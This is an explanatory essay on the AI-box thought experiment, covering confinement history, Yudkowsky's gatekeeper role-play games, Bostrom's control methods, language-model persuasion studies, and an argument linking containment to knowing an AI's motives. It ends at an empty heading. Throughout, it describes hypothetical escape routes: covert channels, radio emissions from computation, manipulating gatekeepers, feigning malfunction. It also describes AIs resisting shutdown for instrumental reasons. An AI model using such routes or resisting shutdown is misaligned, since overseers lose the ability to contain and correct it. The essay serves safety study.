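# The AI-box thought experiment and the claim that containment fails without knowing what drives an AI to escape

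## What is the AI-box thought experiment?

The AI-box thought experiment is about whether people could keep a capable artificial intelligence confined to an isolated computer. The computer has no network connection and controls no machinery. It keeps one link to the outside world, usually a text screen, because an AI that nobody can communicate with would be useless. The AI uses this link to exchange messages with a person who has the power to let it out, and it tries to get out. Whether it would succeed matters because one tempting safety plan is to build the AI first, keep it locked up, and decide afterwards whether to release it.

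A box is any environment built to keep an AI from affecting the outside world except through chosen channels. A channel is any path by which the AI can affect that world, including the answers it gives people. The gatekeeper is the person with the power to release the AI. The AI escapes when it gains more access to the outside world than its operators allowed, either by breaking out or by persuading someone to let it out. A box can be made of software, like the sandboxes in which developers test and run AI agents today. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists more elaborate designs, such as wiping the AI's memory at intervals, encrypting parts of its program, or surrounding it with a virtual world where any hostile intentions would appear first.

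### Where the idea came from

The engineering half of the problem began in computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs private data through a program that somebody else wrote. The program might do its job perfectly and still pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would probably never find out. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem.

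Much of the note lists ways a program can leak data. The program can write to a file that its owner reads later, which Lampson classed as a storage channel. It can hide a few bits of data in the amount of the bill, since the owner has to get a copy. The bill is a legitimate channel, meaning one that is supposed to carry information, but here it carries more than it should. The program can also vary how much it computes, reads and writes, so that another program on the same machine detects the change in speed and decodes it. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one not intended for communication at all.

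Lampson's first rule was total isolation, under which the confined program may not call any other program. He called this "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. A better rule, masking, lets the customer determine all the program's input to its legitimate and covert channels. The customer calculates the bill from published specifications, and the operating system slows the program down or adds meaningless disk activity so that no one can infer anything from its workload. Lampson thought all this might be feasible, though with drawbacks, but he doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

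In Lampson's note, only the people have aims, and the program leaks because its owner wrote it to leak. His classification of channels still applies if an AI with goals of its own takes the program's place, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy shows in *The AI containment problem*. In Yampolskiy's version, the legitimate channel is the text terminal and the covert channel is a processor's cooling fan, which an AI that controlled it could use to send Morse code. Lampson's remedy works less well for an AI. An engineer can remove the AI's control of the fan, but the terminal is harder to secure because, although a customer can compute a bill in advance, anyone who could compute the AI's answers in advance would not need the AI.

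Twenty years after Lampson, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge considered whether a superhuman mind could be confined, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, who agreed that superhuman machines were coming but thought people could hold them behind rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". In his analogy, you are shut in your house with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do, so each minute for them is nearly two years for you. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

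The prisoner in that story is superior only in speed, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. He also expected a strong kind, different in quality, but doubted that speed alone would produce it, since a dog's mind run for a thousand dog-years might never reach a single human insight. His case against the box needed only the weak kind. The analogy also assumes, without argument, that you want to leave the house. Human readers readily accept this because they can imagine being locked up, but a machine's desire to leave would need to be explained.

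The version most people now have in mind dates from July 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, posted a short dialogue to Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology (Yudkowsky, 2002, *AI-Box Experiments*). One speaker proposes sealing the AI in hardware whose only communications channel goes to its original programmers, so that it can't get out until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" one would talk its way out however much security surrounds the box, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker doesn't believe this, since a person can always say no. The second suggests they try it, with a human playing the AI. Yudkowsky had by then played that part twice, in role-playing games over chat.

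Yudkowsky was arguing against people who planned to build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them that it was Friendly, his term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. He described them in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a reply to a sceptic. Such builders do not yet know the AI's goals and plan to learn them by talking to it, which gives the AI a chance to influence them.

### Two ways out

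An AI can escape a box by breaking the barrier or by getting a person to open it. The first route includes Lampson's channels, as well as flaws in software and hardware, which engineers can look for and repair. The second would remain even if the engineers had done everything right. The Alignment Forum entry treats the two as separate challenges, and Yudkowsky's 2002 claim was only about the second. He held that the AI could manipulate the people around it even if it respected every digital and physical precaution.

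Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote for the game, the AI can get out only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. Neither does a gift that the gatekeeper innocently accepts but that a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as a blueprint for a nanotechnological factory. Yudkowsky notes that where security is lax, a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but he excludes this route too because the dispute is over whether a forewarned person with sole authority can resist persuasion.

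Vinge's "helpful advice" would fail under these rules, although it works as an escape. Nobody in his story chooses to free the prisoner. The masters act on a suggestion that looks good, and the prisoner goes free as a side effect. Outside the game, then, the two exits overlap, because an AI that can influence people may get them to weaken the barrier without ever mentioning release.

In another reply in the 2002 thread, Yudkowsky predicted that people would still argue for different arrangements of the box, such as using a sealed laboratory as a larger box, or training the AI with exposure to the outside before shutting it in. He considered both moot if humans cannot keep the AI in the box. With a larger box, someone would still have the authority to open it.

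### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it is after

Boxing is one answer to a broader question, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the control problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes it as a problem of delegation. A sponsor who hires developers faces the old problem of getting employees to do what their employer wants, and the developers face a newer version of it with their AI. Bostrom did not think the developers could rely on watching how the AI behaves, and he divided the remaining methods into two groups.

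Capability control seeks safety by limiting what an AI can do. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site, summarises Bostrom's scheme and lists boxing under this heading, along with incentive methods (giving the AI reasons to cooperate), stunting (keeping the system's abilities or information low) and tripwires (tests that shut the system down when they detect something alarming). Motivation selection seeks safety by shaping what the AI is trying to do. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists several varieties. Direct specification means writing out the rules or goals. Domesticity means giving the system modest ambitions. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for arriving at the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent.

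Capability control differs from the other family of methods in that it is meant to work whatever the AI's motivations are, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Boxing fits this description very well. It is attractive because a secure box would contain both well-meaning and hostile AIs, so developers could use one without first solving the hard problem of giving a machine good goals or checking which goals it has. Incentive methods fit the description badly, since a reward can't influence a system that has no use for it. In a companion piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher adds Bostrom's point that developers would have to put either kind of method in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible for anyone to constrain.

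Vinge had already made a similar distinction in 1993. After rejecting physical confinement, he considered building rules into the machine's mind, with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the model. He doubted this approach too, because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted rivals, which people would then favour.

### What a machine's motive is

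An AI's motive for escape is whatever in its goals, training or situation makes it select actions that lead out of the box. It need not involve any feeling. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against attributing human passions to machines. He is wary even of the word "drive", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for tendencies that advanced AI systems will show unless something counteracts them. To Bostrom, the word suggests an inner urge. He gives the example of people filing tax returns, which nobody would normally say they have a drive to do. They file because not filing would bring trouble and interfere with other things they care about. An AI's escape is better understood in the same way, as a means to its other goals, than as the result of a longing for freedom.

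The example turns on a distinction between two sorts of goal. A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's illustrations are deliberately inhuman, and one of them is an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to calculate decimal places of pi, indefinitely. An instrumental goal is what a system pursues because it helps with something else. The pi machine need not value its own existence in the slightest. But once somebody switches it off it produces no more digits, so it has a reason to stay on, and staying on is an instrumental goal. Escape would usually be instrumental as well. If there are faster computers outside the box, or if the operators plan to shut the machine down on Friday, then leaving means more digits. (The thesis that very different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation, goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)

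The definition includes training and situation because an AI can have a motive to escape without wanting freedom. Suppose developers train a system to finish whatever task they set, then give it one it cannot finish inside its sandbox. The system may get around the sandbox as it would any other obstacle, even though escape is not one of its final goals.

### The claim at issue

People now also use the thought experiment to argue that no box that leaves a highly capable AI useful is safe to rely on unless its builders understand why the AI would try to escape. This claim goes beyond Vinge's or Yudkowsky's. On this view, stronger barriers, narrower channels and stricter gatekeepers may delay an escape, but they cannot replace that understanding.

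The claim is a reconstruction from ideas that different writers hold. Vinge argues against confinement without discussing how well people understand the AI they confine, and Yudkowsky's dialogue is about whether a gatekeeper can keep refusing to let the AI out.

The claim concerns what a laboratory knows about its AI's motives, as well as the motives themselves. Suppose two laboratories keep identical AIs in identical boxes, and neither AI has any motive to leave. The first laboratory has good evidence of this, while the second has noticed only that nothing has gone wrong so far. According to the claim, the second laboratory should not rely on its box, even though its AI will not try to leave. The claim makes understanding an AI's motives necessary for a safe box, but leaves open what else the box would need. A laboratory might therefore know that its AI calculates pi and would calculate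 faster elsewhere, and still fail to contain it.

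## What did the role-played AI-box games show?

The sceptic in Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue believes that anyone who has firmly decided to keep an AI in its box can always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky designed his games to test this belief. The person playing the AI wins if the gatekeeper agrees to open the box.

### The rules

Yudkowsky's first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. He later wrote a fuller protocol, which requires the gatekeeper to keep talking until the time is up but allows resistance by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate within the game, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The only real money involved is a sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out.

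Several of the rules favour the AI's side. The AI player decides how every test of the AI turns out, so a gatekeeper who asks to inspect its source code sees whatever the AI player chooses to show. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper may not consult real friends or insist that the AI convince a committee as well. Yudkowsky presented the game as a way to resolve a disputed question rather than as a fair contest, and wrote that if one side had no chance of winning, that would be a legitimate answer.

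Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. When someone on the mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused, because he didn't want readers saying "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He thought people would find it harder to convince themselves it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper. This reasoning has some merit, because an AI player may tailor an argument to one person, and a stranger who sees through it learns little about how they would respond to one tailored to them. But the rule also prevents outsiders from checking how the outcome came about.

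### The record

In March 2002 Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out and gave up $10. In July David McFadzean did the same with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky's policy at the time was to play only against people who really wanted to contain a superhuman AI in a box and who said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them.

He relaxed that policy for three more games, which he described in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. They seemed to him more curious than convinced, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game and lost the next two. Then he stopped, explaining, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He has said nothing about his method except that it involved no clever trick.

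Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones, but five games are too few to show that gatekeepers hold out once serious money is involved. If the stakes made no difference, three wins scattered at random over five games would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time.

Other people took up the game. *AI boxing*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site where many of the players met, lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin. He approached his own subjects and set no time limit. According to the entry, he often got out, but not always.

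A player called Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage then won one game as gatekeeper and another as the AI. In the game Tuxedage won as the AI, the gatekeeper, SoundLogic, played under altered rules that forbade multitasking and one-letter replies. When asked later, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to open the box. Such second thoughts don't make a gatekeeper safer to rely on, because the AI only has to persuade the gatekeeper for long enough to open the box.

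Tuxedage received many challenges and accepted the two highest bids, at $300 for a game, or $750 if the AI got out. Tuxedage reported that September, in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, that both gatekeepers had won. The game against Alexei, who had negotiated the right to decide the facts of the fictional world, lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The game against an anonymous gatekeeper lasted five hours. Tuxedage's overall record was then three wins and three losses, including games as gatekeeper. Tuxedage had won one of four games as the AI.

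The AI's side also lost two other games, though both gatekeeper victories were odd. *AI box log* is a rare published transcript, in which a gatekeeper called Dorikka kept the AI in because nobody had shown it to be safe. At first Dorikka also declined to use its answers. The AI player protested that this only proved that an oracle, an AI that just answers questions, is a bad idea. A commenter agreed that a gatekeeper who won't use the AI's output has in effect conceded that the box is unreliable. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper stalled for over two hours and never agreed to a release, which counts as successful containment under Yudkowsky's rules. Yet by the end the AI had the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and nanobots it had designed were loose in the atmosphere.

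A more recent report, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), came from Datawitch, the losing gatekeeper. Datawitch had been certain that losing was impossible, but gave in to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours. They played for no money and had not announced the game in advance. Several readers replied that they would never lose as gatekeeper, and two offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 on it.

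### What a release is worth as evidence

A single honest release disproves the literal claim that a gatekeeper can always say no, even though there were few games and the players chose themselves. But the secrecy rule makes it hard to establish that a release was honest. One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that a gatekeeper might have agreed to pretend, perhaps for a bribe, or because a story about an escaped AI would make people take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky says that he bribed nobody and kept to the spirit of the test. Another reader suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and report on such suspicions without publishing it. This had already happened in part with Tuxedage's games, where someone who read the SoundLogic log confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, so there is better evidence for that release than for most.

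Even when a release was honest, the gatekeeper knew it was a game and that the only consequence would be a small loss of money or pride. Someone guarding a real AI would have far more to fear from opening the box, but might also have more to hope for if they had come to believe that the AI was benevolent.

The games are poor evidence of how often gatekeepers would give way, because the numbers are small and the players were volunteers. Most of the known players came from one online community with an unusual interest in arguments about AI. Nobody kept a register of games, and gatekeepers who win easily have little reason to write about it. One of Datawitch's readers, who had won "predictably" as gatekeeper, raised this concern about publication bias. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

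The games are more informative about overconfidence. Before playing, Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of getting out, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave less than 1%. Both gatekeepers won but said afterwards that they had come close to losing, and the anonymous one now put Tuxedage's chances against an average person at 90%. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade you is a terrible way to estimate how likely you are to be persuaded. That is a good objection to the sceptic in the dialogue, who is confident because he can't imagine such an argument. The gatekeepers' testimony is somewhat less reliable because both had paid $300 for the experience, and Tuxedage wondered whether they were rationalising the purchase.

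A real gatekeeper would also have help. A commenter on the frustrating game said the natural response to a plausible argument from a boxed AI would be to think about it overnight and then ask other smart people, which the rules forbid. A laboratory could divide the authority to open the box among several people, or examine the AI with instruments it doesn't control. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers as a variant worth trying, but said he didn't have time to run it.

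Defenders of the games reply that the AI's side is at a greater disadvantage, because a human has to play it. Datawitch adds that a human player has a couple of hours, while a real AI could work on its gatekeeper every day for as long as the job lasts. The player also can't win by copying itself to another computer. If people sometimes win despite these limits, Datawitch argues, that is at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could. This seems about right, with the emphasis on "weak". Datawitch was already sure that a superintelligence could break out, and says that holding firm in the game would not have changed that view. Since the game could only have confirmed the belief, its result can't add much support.

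### How persuasive are actual language models?

Researchers can now test persuasion with a real AI instead of a person playing one, and with thousands of participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no conversation. The strongest models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points in conversations that lasted about nine minutes on average. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

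Yudkowsky's argument depends on persuasive power rising steeply with intelligence, and the study is mildly reassuring on this point. Across models that differed in scale by a factor of more than 10,000, persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in training computation. Extra training after the main run could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. However, none of the models was superhuman in general, and the trend may not hold for one that is.

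Comparisons with human persuaders are closer to the original dispute. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 test that compared four leading models with a human advocate. On immigration, every model was more persuasive than the human. The comparison was uneven, though, because the human appeared in a video of a minute or less while the chatbots held a conversation.

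Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the humans a much better chance. In four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, people typed to either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points. It also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

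The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, at about 50 words per message and a minute and a half per reply. Without the limit, it had averaged 294 words and answered almost at once. This suggests that a gatekeeper could remove some of an AI's persuasive advantage by using a slow, narrow text channel, though even with these limits the AI was as persuasive as champion debaters.

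However, changing someone's opinion may not be enough to get them to open the box. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But there was no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed attitudes and how many extra signatures it produced. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

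The participants in these studies had not resolved in advance to resist, and little depended on whether they did. With a committed gatekeeper, the AI has to persuade someone who opposes release to act, with far higher stakes than signing a petition. The experiments establish that language models can out-argue very good human persuaders in text, under controlled conditions that the role-played games never had, but they don't show how a forewarned gatekeeper would fare over months.

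### Where the wish to leave comes from

In every one of the games, the AI tries to get out because the rules make escape the only way the AI player can win, so nobody can usefully play an AI that is content to stay. The games therefore assume a desire to escape and don't test what causes it, although people cite them to support the claim that a box is unsafe unless its builders know why the AI would want to leave. The rules also prevent the gatekeeper from finding out why, because the AI player may invent the AI's history and choose what an inspection of its code reveals. The gatekeeper has no way to tell an honest AI from one that is pretending.

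The persuasion experiments have the same gap, since the researchers told the models what to argue for. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much this matters by comparing models instructed to take a side with models that simply discussed a political topic. The instructed models shifted people's views considerably, while the others had no detectable effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) raises a related problem with earlier experiments, which measured how far models could influence people but not how often the models used manipulation.

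## How does the argument run from a leaky box to the need to know an AI's motives?

The claim that a box is unsafe unless its builders understand why the AI would leave needs an argument connecting containment to motive. Several authors together supply the steps.

1. A box that is of any use has a channel.
2. A capable enough AI that searches for a way through will probably find one its builders missed.
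3. So the safety of a useful box rests on the AI's not searching.
4. Whether the AI searches depends on its motives.
5. So nobody can vouch for the box without understanding those motives.

Steps 3 and 5 are inferences, so the argument depends on the other three. The philosopher David Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all hold that a useful box has a channel, and they expect a superintelligent AI to find a way through. Vinge expected the same of a mind that was merely fast. The inference that safety depends on the AI not searching for a way out is closest to Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, a design rule. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both assume that whether an AI searches depends on its motives, since both want to build AIs that would not try to leave.

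None of them states the last step explicitly. It also needs a premise missing from the list, that you can vouch for something only if you have evidence about whatever its safety depends on. People apply this standard to bridges and medicines, and it is hard to object to. But it concerns what the builders know, while the earlier premises concern what the AI can and would do, and the shift is easy to miss.

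### Why a useful box has a channel

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, was at first more hopeful about boxes. According to a blogger's report of a talk he gave, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he thought the most plausible route to superhuman AI was to evolve it inside simulated worlds, and that this was also the safest route because people could control the effects. The worlds would contain no "red pills", a term he borrowed from the film *The Matrix* for anything that lets an inhabitant out.

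In a 2010 paper, Chalmers kept the idea of confining an AI but gave up the promise that nothing would leak. He described an ideal "leakproof singularity", in which machine intelligence grows explosively inside a completely sealed virtual environment, and argued that it was "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI must have some effect on people to be useful or even interesting. At a minimum, somebody must observe it, and observation already carries information out of the box. An AI that nobody ever observed would leak nothing, but there would be no reason to build it.

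An AI that can send information out of its box has not yet escaped. Chalmers argues that the observers could let it out, since they presumably have some means of giving it more access, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on that access. An AI that can talk to them can describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will otherwise die in the coming months. An AI that can't talk to them but has read human texts could work out how to behave so that they let it out. The builders would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. It is too late to do this for today's language models, which learn from large amounts of human text. Even an AI that had read nothing might find traces of its designers in the quirks of its world, or make plans based on the possibility that designers exist. Chalmers concludes that no virtual world is likely to hold a superintelligence,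 and that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will."

He still recommended boxes for early and less capable systems, partly so that people could find out whether those systems were benign before giving them more access. This reverses the order of the argument above, because the builders rely on the box first and learn the AI's motives afterwards. His recommendation is consistent with that argument only if the AI is too weak to escape during that period.

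Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares give a more concrete version of the dilemma in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody was allowed near them, the AI would be "safe, but useless". Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, and that everyone hopes she will use its advice to produce miraculous new technology. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and she will then be acting as the AI's arms and legs. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the AI doesn't have to persuade her to open anything. It could leave every barrier intact and still act on the world through work she was glad to do.

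The story of Alice makes it very hard to deny that a useful box has a channel. The paper's further claim, that once you let the AI affect the world "you lose the safety in the process", is too strong as a general rule. In *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) grants that confined AIs that only answer questions are "not particularly safe", since people can still fall into traps, give in to manipulation or come to depend on the answers. But he calls them "strictly safer than general AIs", and people can add further precautions.

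Bostrom describes narrower channels, including an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions with one bit and one that accepts only mathematical questions in a formal language. If a simple program can check the oracle's proof, a mathematician gets something valuable without having to trust the AI. A wider channel generally makes an AI both more useful and more dangerous, but not necessarily at the same rate, and a lot depends on whether people can check the output. The dilemma is worst for inventions that no human can check. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the whole reason for building a superintelligence is to achieve feats beyond any human.

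Their short answer to the question in their title is "They won't." Sceptics used to tell them that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom. Now, they write, developers connect their AIs to the internet, let them run arbitrary code within limits that regularly fail, and give them access to people's email. They argue that a connected AI makes more money, and that a company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one. This account fits commercial products better than testing, where laboratories do use sandboxes. It also doesn't show that boxes fail. If a company never boxes its AI, people depend on the AI's motives because nothing else stands in the way, even if excellent boxes are available.

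### Why a search would probably succeed

An AI with no network connection or robotic arms might still affect the outside world. Bostrom points out that it might generate radio waves just by "thinking", because computation moves electrons around its circuits and some patterns of movement would act as a transmitter. A metal mesh around the computer would block the signal, but the builders would install it only if somebody had thought of the problem, and Bostrom wonders how many equally subtle weaknesses nobody has thought of. He says that whenever a seemingly foolproof design turns out to have a flaw, people should become less confident about the others.

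Bostrom used human examples to argue that an AI would get out "sooner or later" in a 2015 TED talk, which a LessWrong comment, *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, quotes at length. Hackers find software bugs all the time. They also get across air gaps, where a computer has no connection to any network, by tricking employees. An AI might pretend to malfunction so that its programmers would open it up and look at its source code, which would give it a chance to manipulate them.

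Hackers are a useful comparison, but most of the systems they break into are used by thousands of people every day and weren't designed to keep anything in. A box built to hold a single AI should have fewer holes. The examples are good evidence that builders can't be sure they have closed every escape route, but weaker evidence that an AI searching for one would probably succeed. The stronger claim requires assuming that the AI is much better than people at finding holes, as Bostrom does when he discusses superintelligence.

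Bostrom still sees a use for the box. It is easy to set up, works even with AIs whose designers gave no thought to safety, combines with most other methods, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened anyway. But it makes the AI less useful and may give people a false sense of security. He advises treating physical confinement as "icing on the cake". He calls capability control in general "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", because unless people intend to confine a superintelligence forever, they will eventually need to give it motives they can accept.

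It is hard to find a good time to give an AI human values. A simple system may be unable to represent them at all, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist any change to its goals, and would have instrumental reasons to do so. *Superintelligence 20*, a later instalment of the reading group's notes on the book, suggests that the builders couldn't just leave the AI switched off until it was intelligent enough to understand human values, because it would have to run for a while, learning about the world, before it had the necessary concepts. It would be pursuing some goals or other during that time, and the box is meant to contain it in the meantime.

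Other people have stated Bostrom's view more flatly than he did. A university seminar's map of his reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, describes capability control as "ineffective and unreliable" for superintelligent systems and motivation selection as the only method with a chance of avoiding disaster. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, wrote that it is "generally agreed" that capability control is at best temporary, but he cites only Bostrom's book for this. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* are less pessimistic, suggesting that a controlled AI might, with the right handling, be almost as useful as one that shared its owners' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. If so, a temporary measure might last long enough.

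Bostrom wants builders to give AIs good motives, but that differs from claiming that a box is unreliable until they know the AI's motives. He comes closest to this claim when he discusses rewarding an AI for cooperating. He says it might be hard to set the reward without specific knowledge of what drives the AI, because some AIs would take extreme risks for a small chance of controlling a large share of the universe. The same reasoning applies to a box that deters escape by shutting down any AI caught trying. The threat might always deter an AI with little to gain outside, but another AI might keep trying even if it was very unlikely to succeed.

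### Why not to start the search

*Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states Yudkowsky's rule that designers should build an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. Under this rule, designers who want an off switch should first ask how to make an AI that wants the switch to exist, instead of how to guard the switch against the AI.

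The entry treats an AI as something that searches through possible plans for one that would accomplish its task. If the builders disconnect such an AI from the internet, it can still search for a way to get online, and they are only trying to make sure that it finds none. The search may cover kinds of plan that never occurred to them, so even if they had closed every route, they would find it hard to be confident of that. The entry gives the example of an AI that produces mobile-phone signals by carefully timing its use of memory, but immediately adds that any route somebody can write down is one that humans would consider. Listing clever escapes therefore can't reassure the builders about the routes they haven't thought of.

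Under the principle, then, builders shouldn't run the search at all. If a computation starts looking for ways to outwit its operators, the design has already failed, even if the computation never finds one. Arbital compares the box to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but having a shell doesn't make it acceptable to plan a meltdown. Similarly, builders should keep the AI off the internet but design it as though it will get access anyway. If it then tries to escape, they should be very surprised and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

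Yudkowsky (2017), in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, applies the rule to boxes. He says builders should ask how to make an agent that has "no motive to affect anything outside the box" before they start thinking about twelve layers of metal mesh and fifteen metres of concrete. He is cautious about going further and making the AI want to be in the box, because such an AI might build a superintelligence outside to make extra sure that it stayed in.

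The reactor is a good comparison for the planning, but it differs from an AI box in a way that supports the argument. Engineers can rate the reactor's shell without considering motive, because they can calculate roughly what a meltdown would do to it and molten fuel doesn't deliberately concentrate on the thinnest part of the wall. An AI that wants to get out will concentrate on the weakest part of its box, so two identical boxes can face very different strains depending on whether the AIs inside want to escape.

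A companion entry, Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, raises a difficulty for the premise that searching depends on motives. Opposing an AI, as boxing does, means trying to stop it from succeeding at something it would do if it could. Directing it means giving it aims good enough that nobody would mind if its searches succeeded. A limited AI doesn't think at all about domains its programmers haven't approved, so it would do nothing with a sudden internet connection, however bad its goals were. The premise is therefore false if "motive" means only goals, because an AI with terrible goals might never search. If the word means whatever makes an AI select actions that lead out of the box, then the builders also have to understand the limits on its search.

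Arbital calls following the principle a major open problem, because a sufficiently smart AI that searches for ways to fetch coffee will by default also search for ways to stop people from shutting it down.

### What the number of attempts does to a box

Suppose that each attempt to escape from a box has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independent of the other attempts. If the AI makes 10,000 attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.999 raised to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. The AI therefore has about a 99.995% chance of getting out at least once.

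Suppose the same box holds a different AI, which tries to escape in only one run in 10,000. The chance of an escape in any given run is then one in 10 million, and the risk over 10,000 runs is about 0.1%.

The builders could reach the same 0.1% with an AI that tried to escape on every run, but they would need a barrier 10,000 times better, letting through only one attempt in 10 million. In principle, then, a strong enough box can make up for bad motives. A defender of the argument has to reply that no builder could show a box was that strong against an AI better at finding holes than the people who tested it.

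The independence assumption holds only if "one in 1,000" means that every attempt has its own small chance of success, like a throw of a die. It might instead mean that the builders think there is one chance in 1,000 that the box has a hole the AI can find. The total risk would then stay at about 0.1% however often the AI tries, because if there is no hole, all 10,000 attempts fail. Most real cases probably lie between the two, since many attempts would be variations on one idea and would fail for the same reason. But an AI that learns from its failures will have better odds on later attempts than on the first, so the simple calculation overestimates how long the box will hold it.

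Independent throws also don't affect one another, whereas a failed escape may alert the operators. Suppose they notice half of the failed attempts and shut the AI down for good the first time they catch one. The chance that it ever gets out falls from 99.995% to about 0.2%. Even if they notice only one failure in a hundred, it falls to about 9%. This works only if the operators leave the AI off. Bostrom warns that a tripwire adds no safety if impatient managers switch the system back on, either as it was or after a token change that prevents the alarm from going off again.

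The figure of one run in 10,000 has a similar weakness. All the runs use the same AI, so whatever causes an attempt in one run may cause attempts in thousands of others under the right circumstances. Perhaps the AI tries to get out only when it can't finish a task inside the box, and the testers happened to give it tasks it could nearly always finish. Its rate of attempts would then stay low until someone gave it many tasks it couldn't finish there. A low rate is reassuring only if you have some idea why the few attempts occurred, and this is the best reason to think that builders need to understand the AI's motives as well as count its escape attempts.

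Combining methods raises a related problem. Several independent safety mechanisms should improve the odds, so Bostrom recommends trying to make an AI both unable and unwilling to leave its box. But these two mechanisms are not fully independent. If the builders test the box with an AI that has no motive to leave, they learn little about how well the box would work when they need it, which is if the AI's motives go wrong.

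### Three conclusions that people run together

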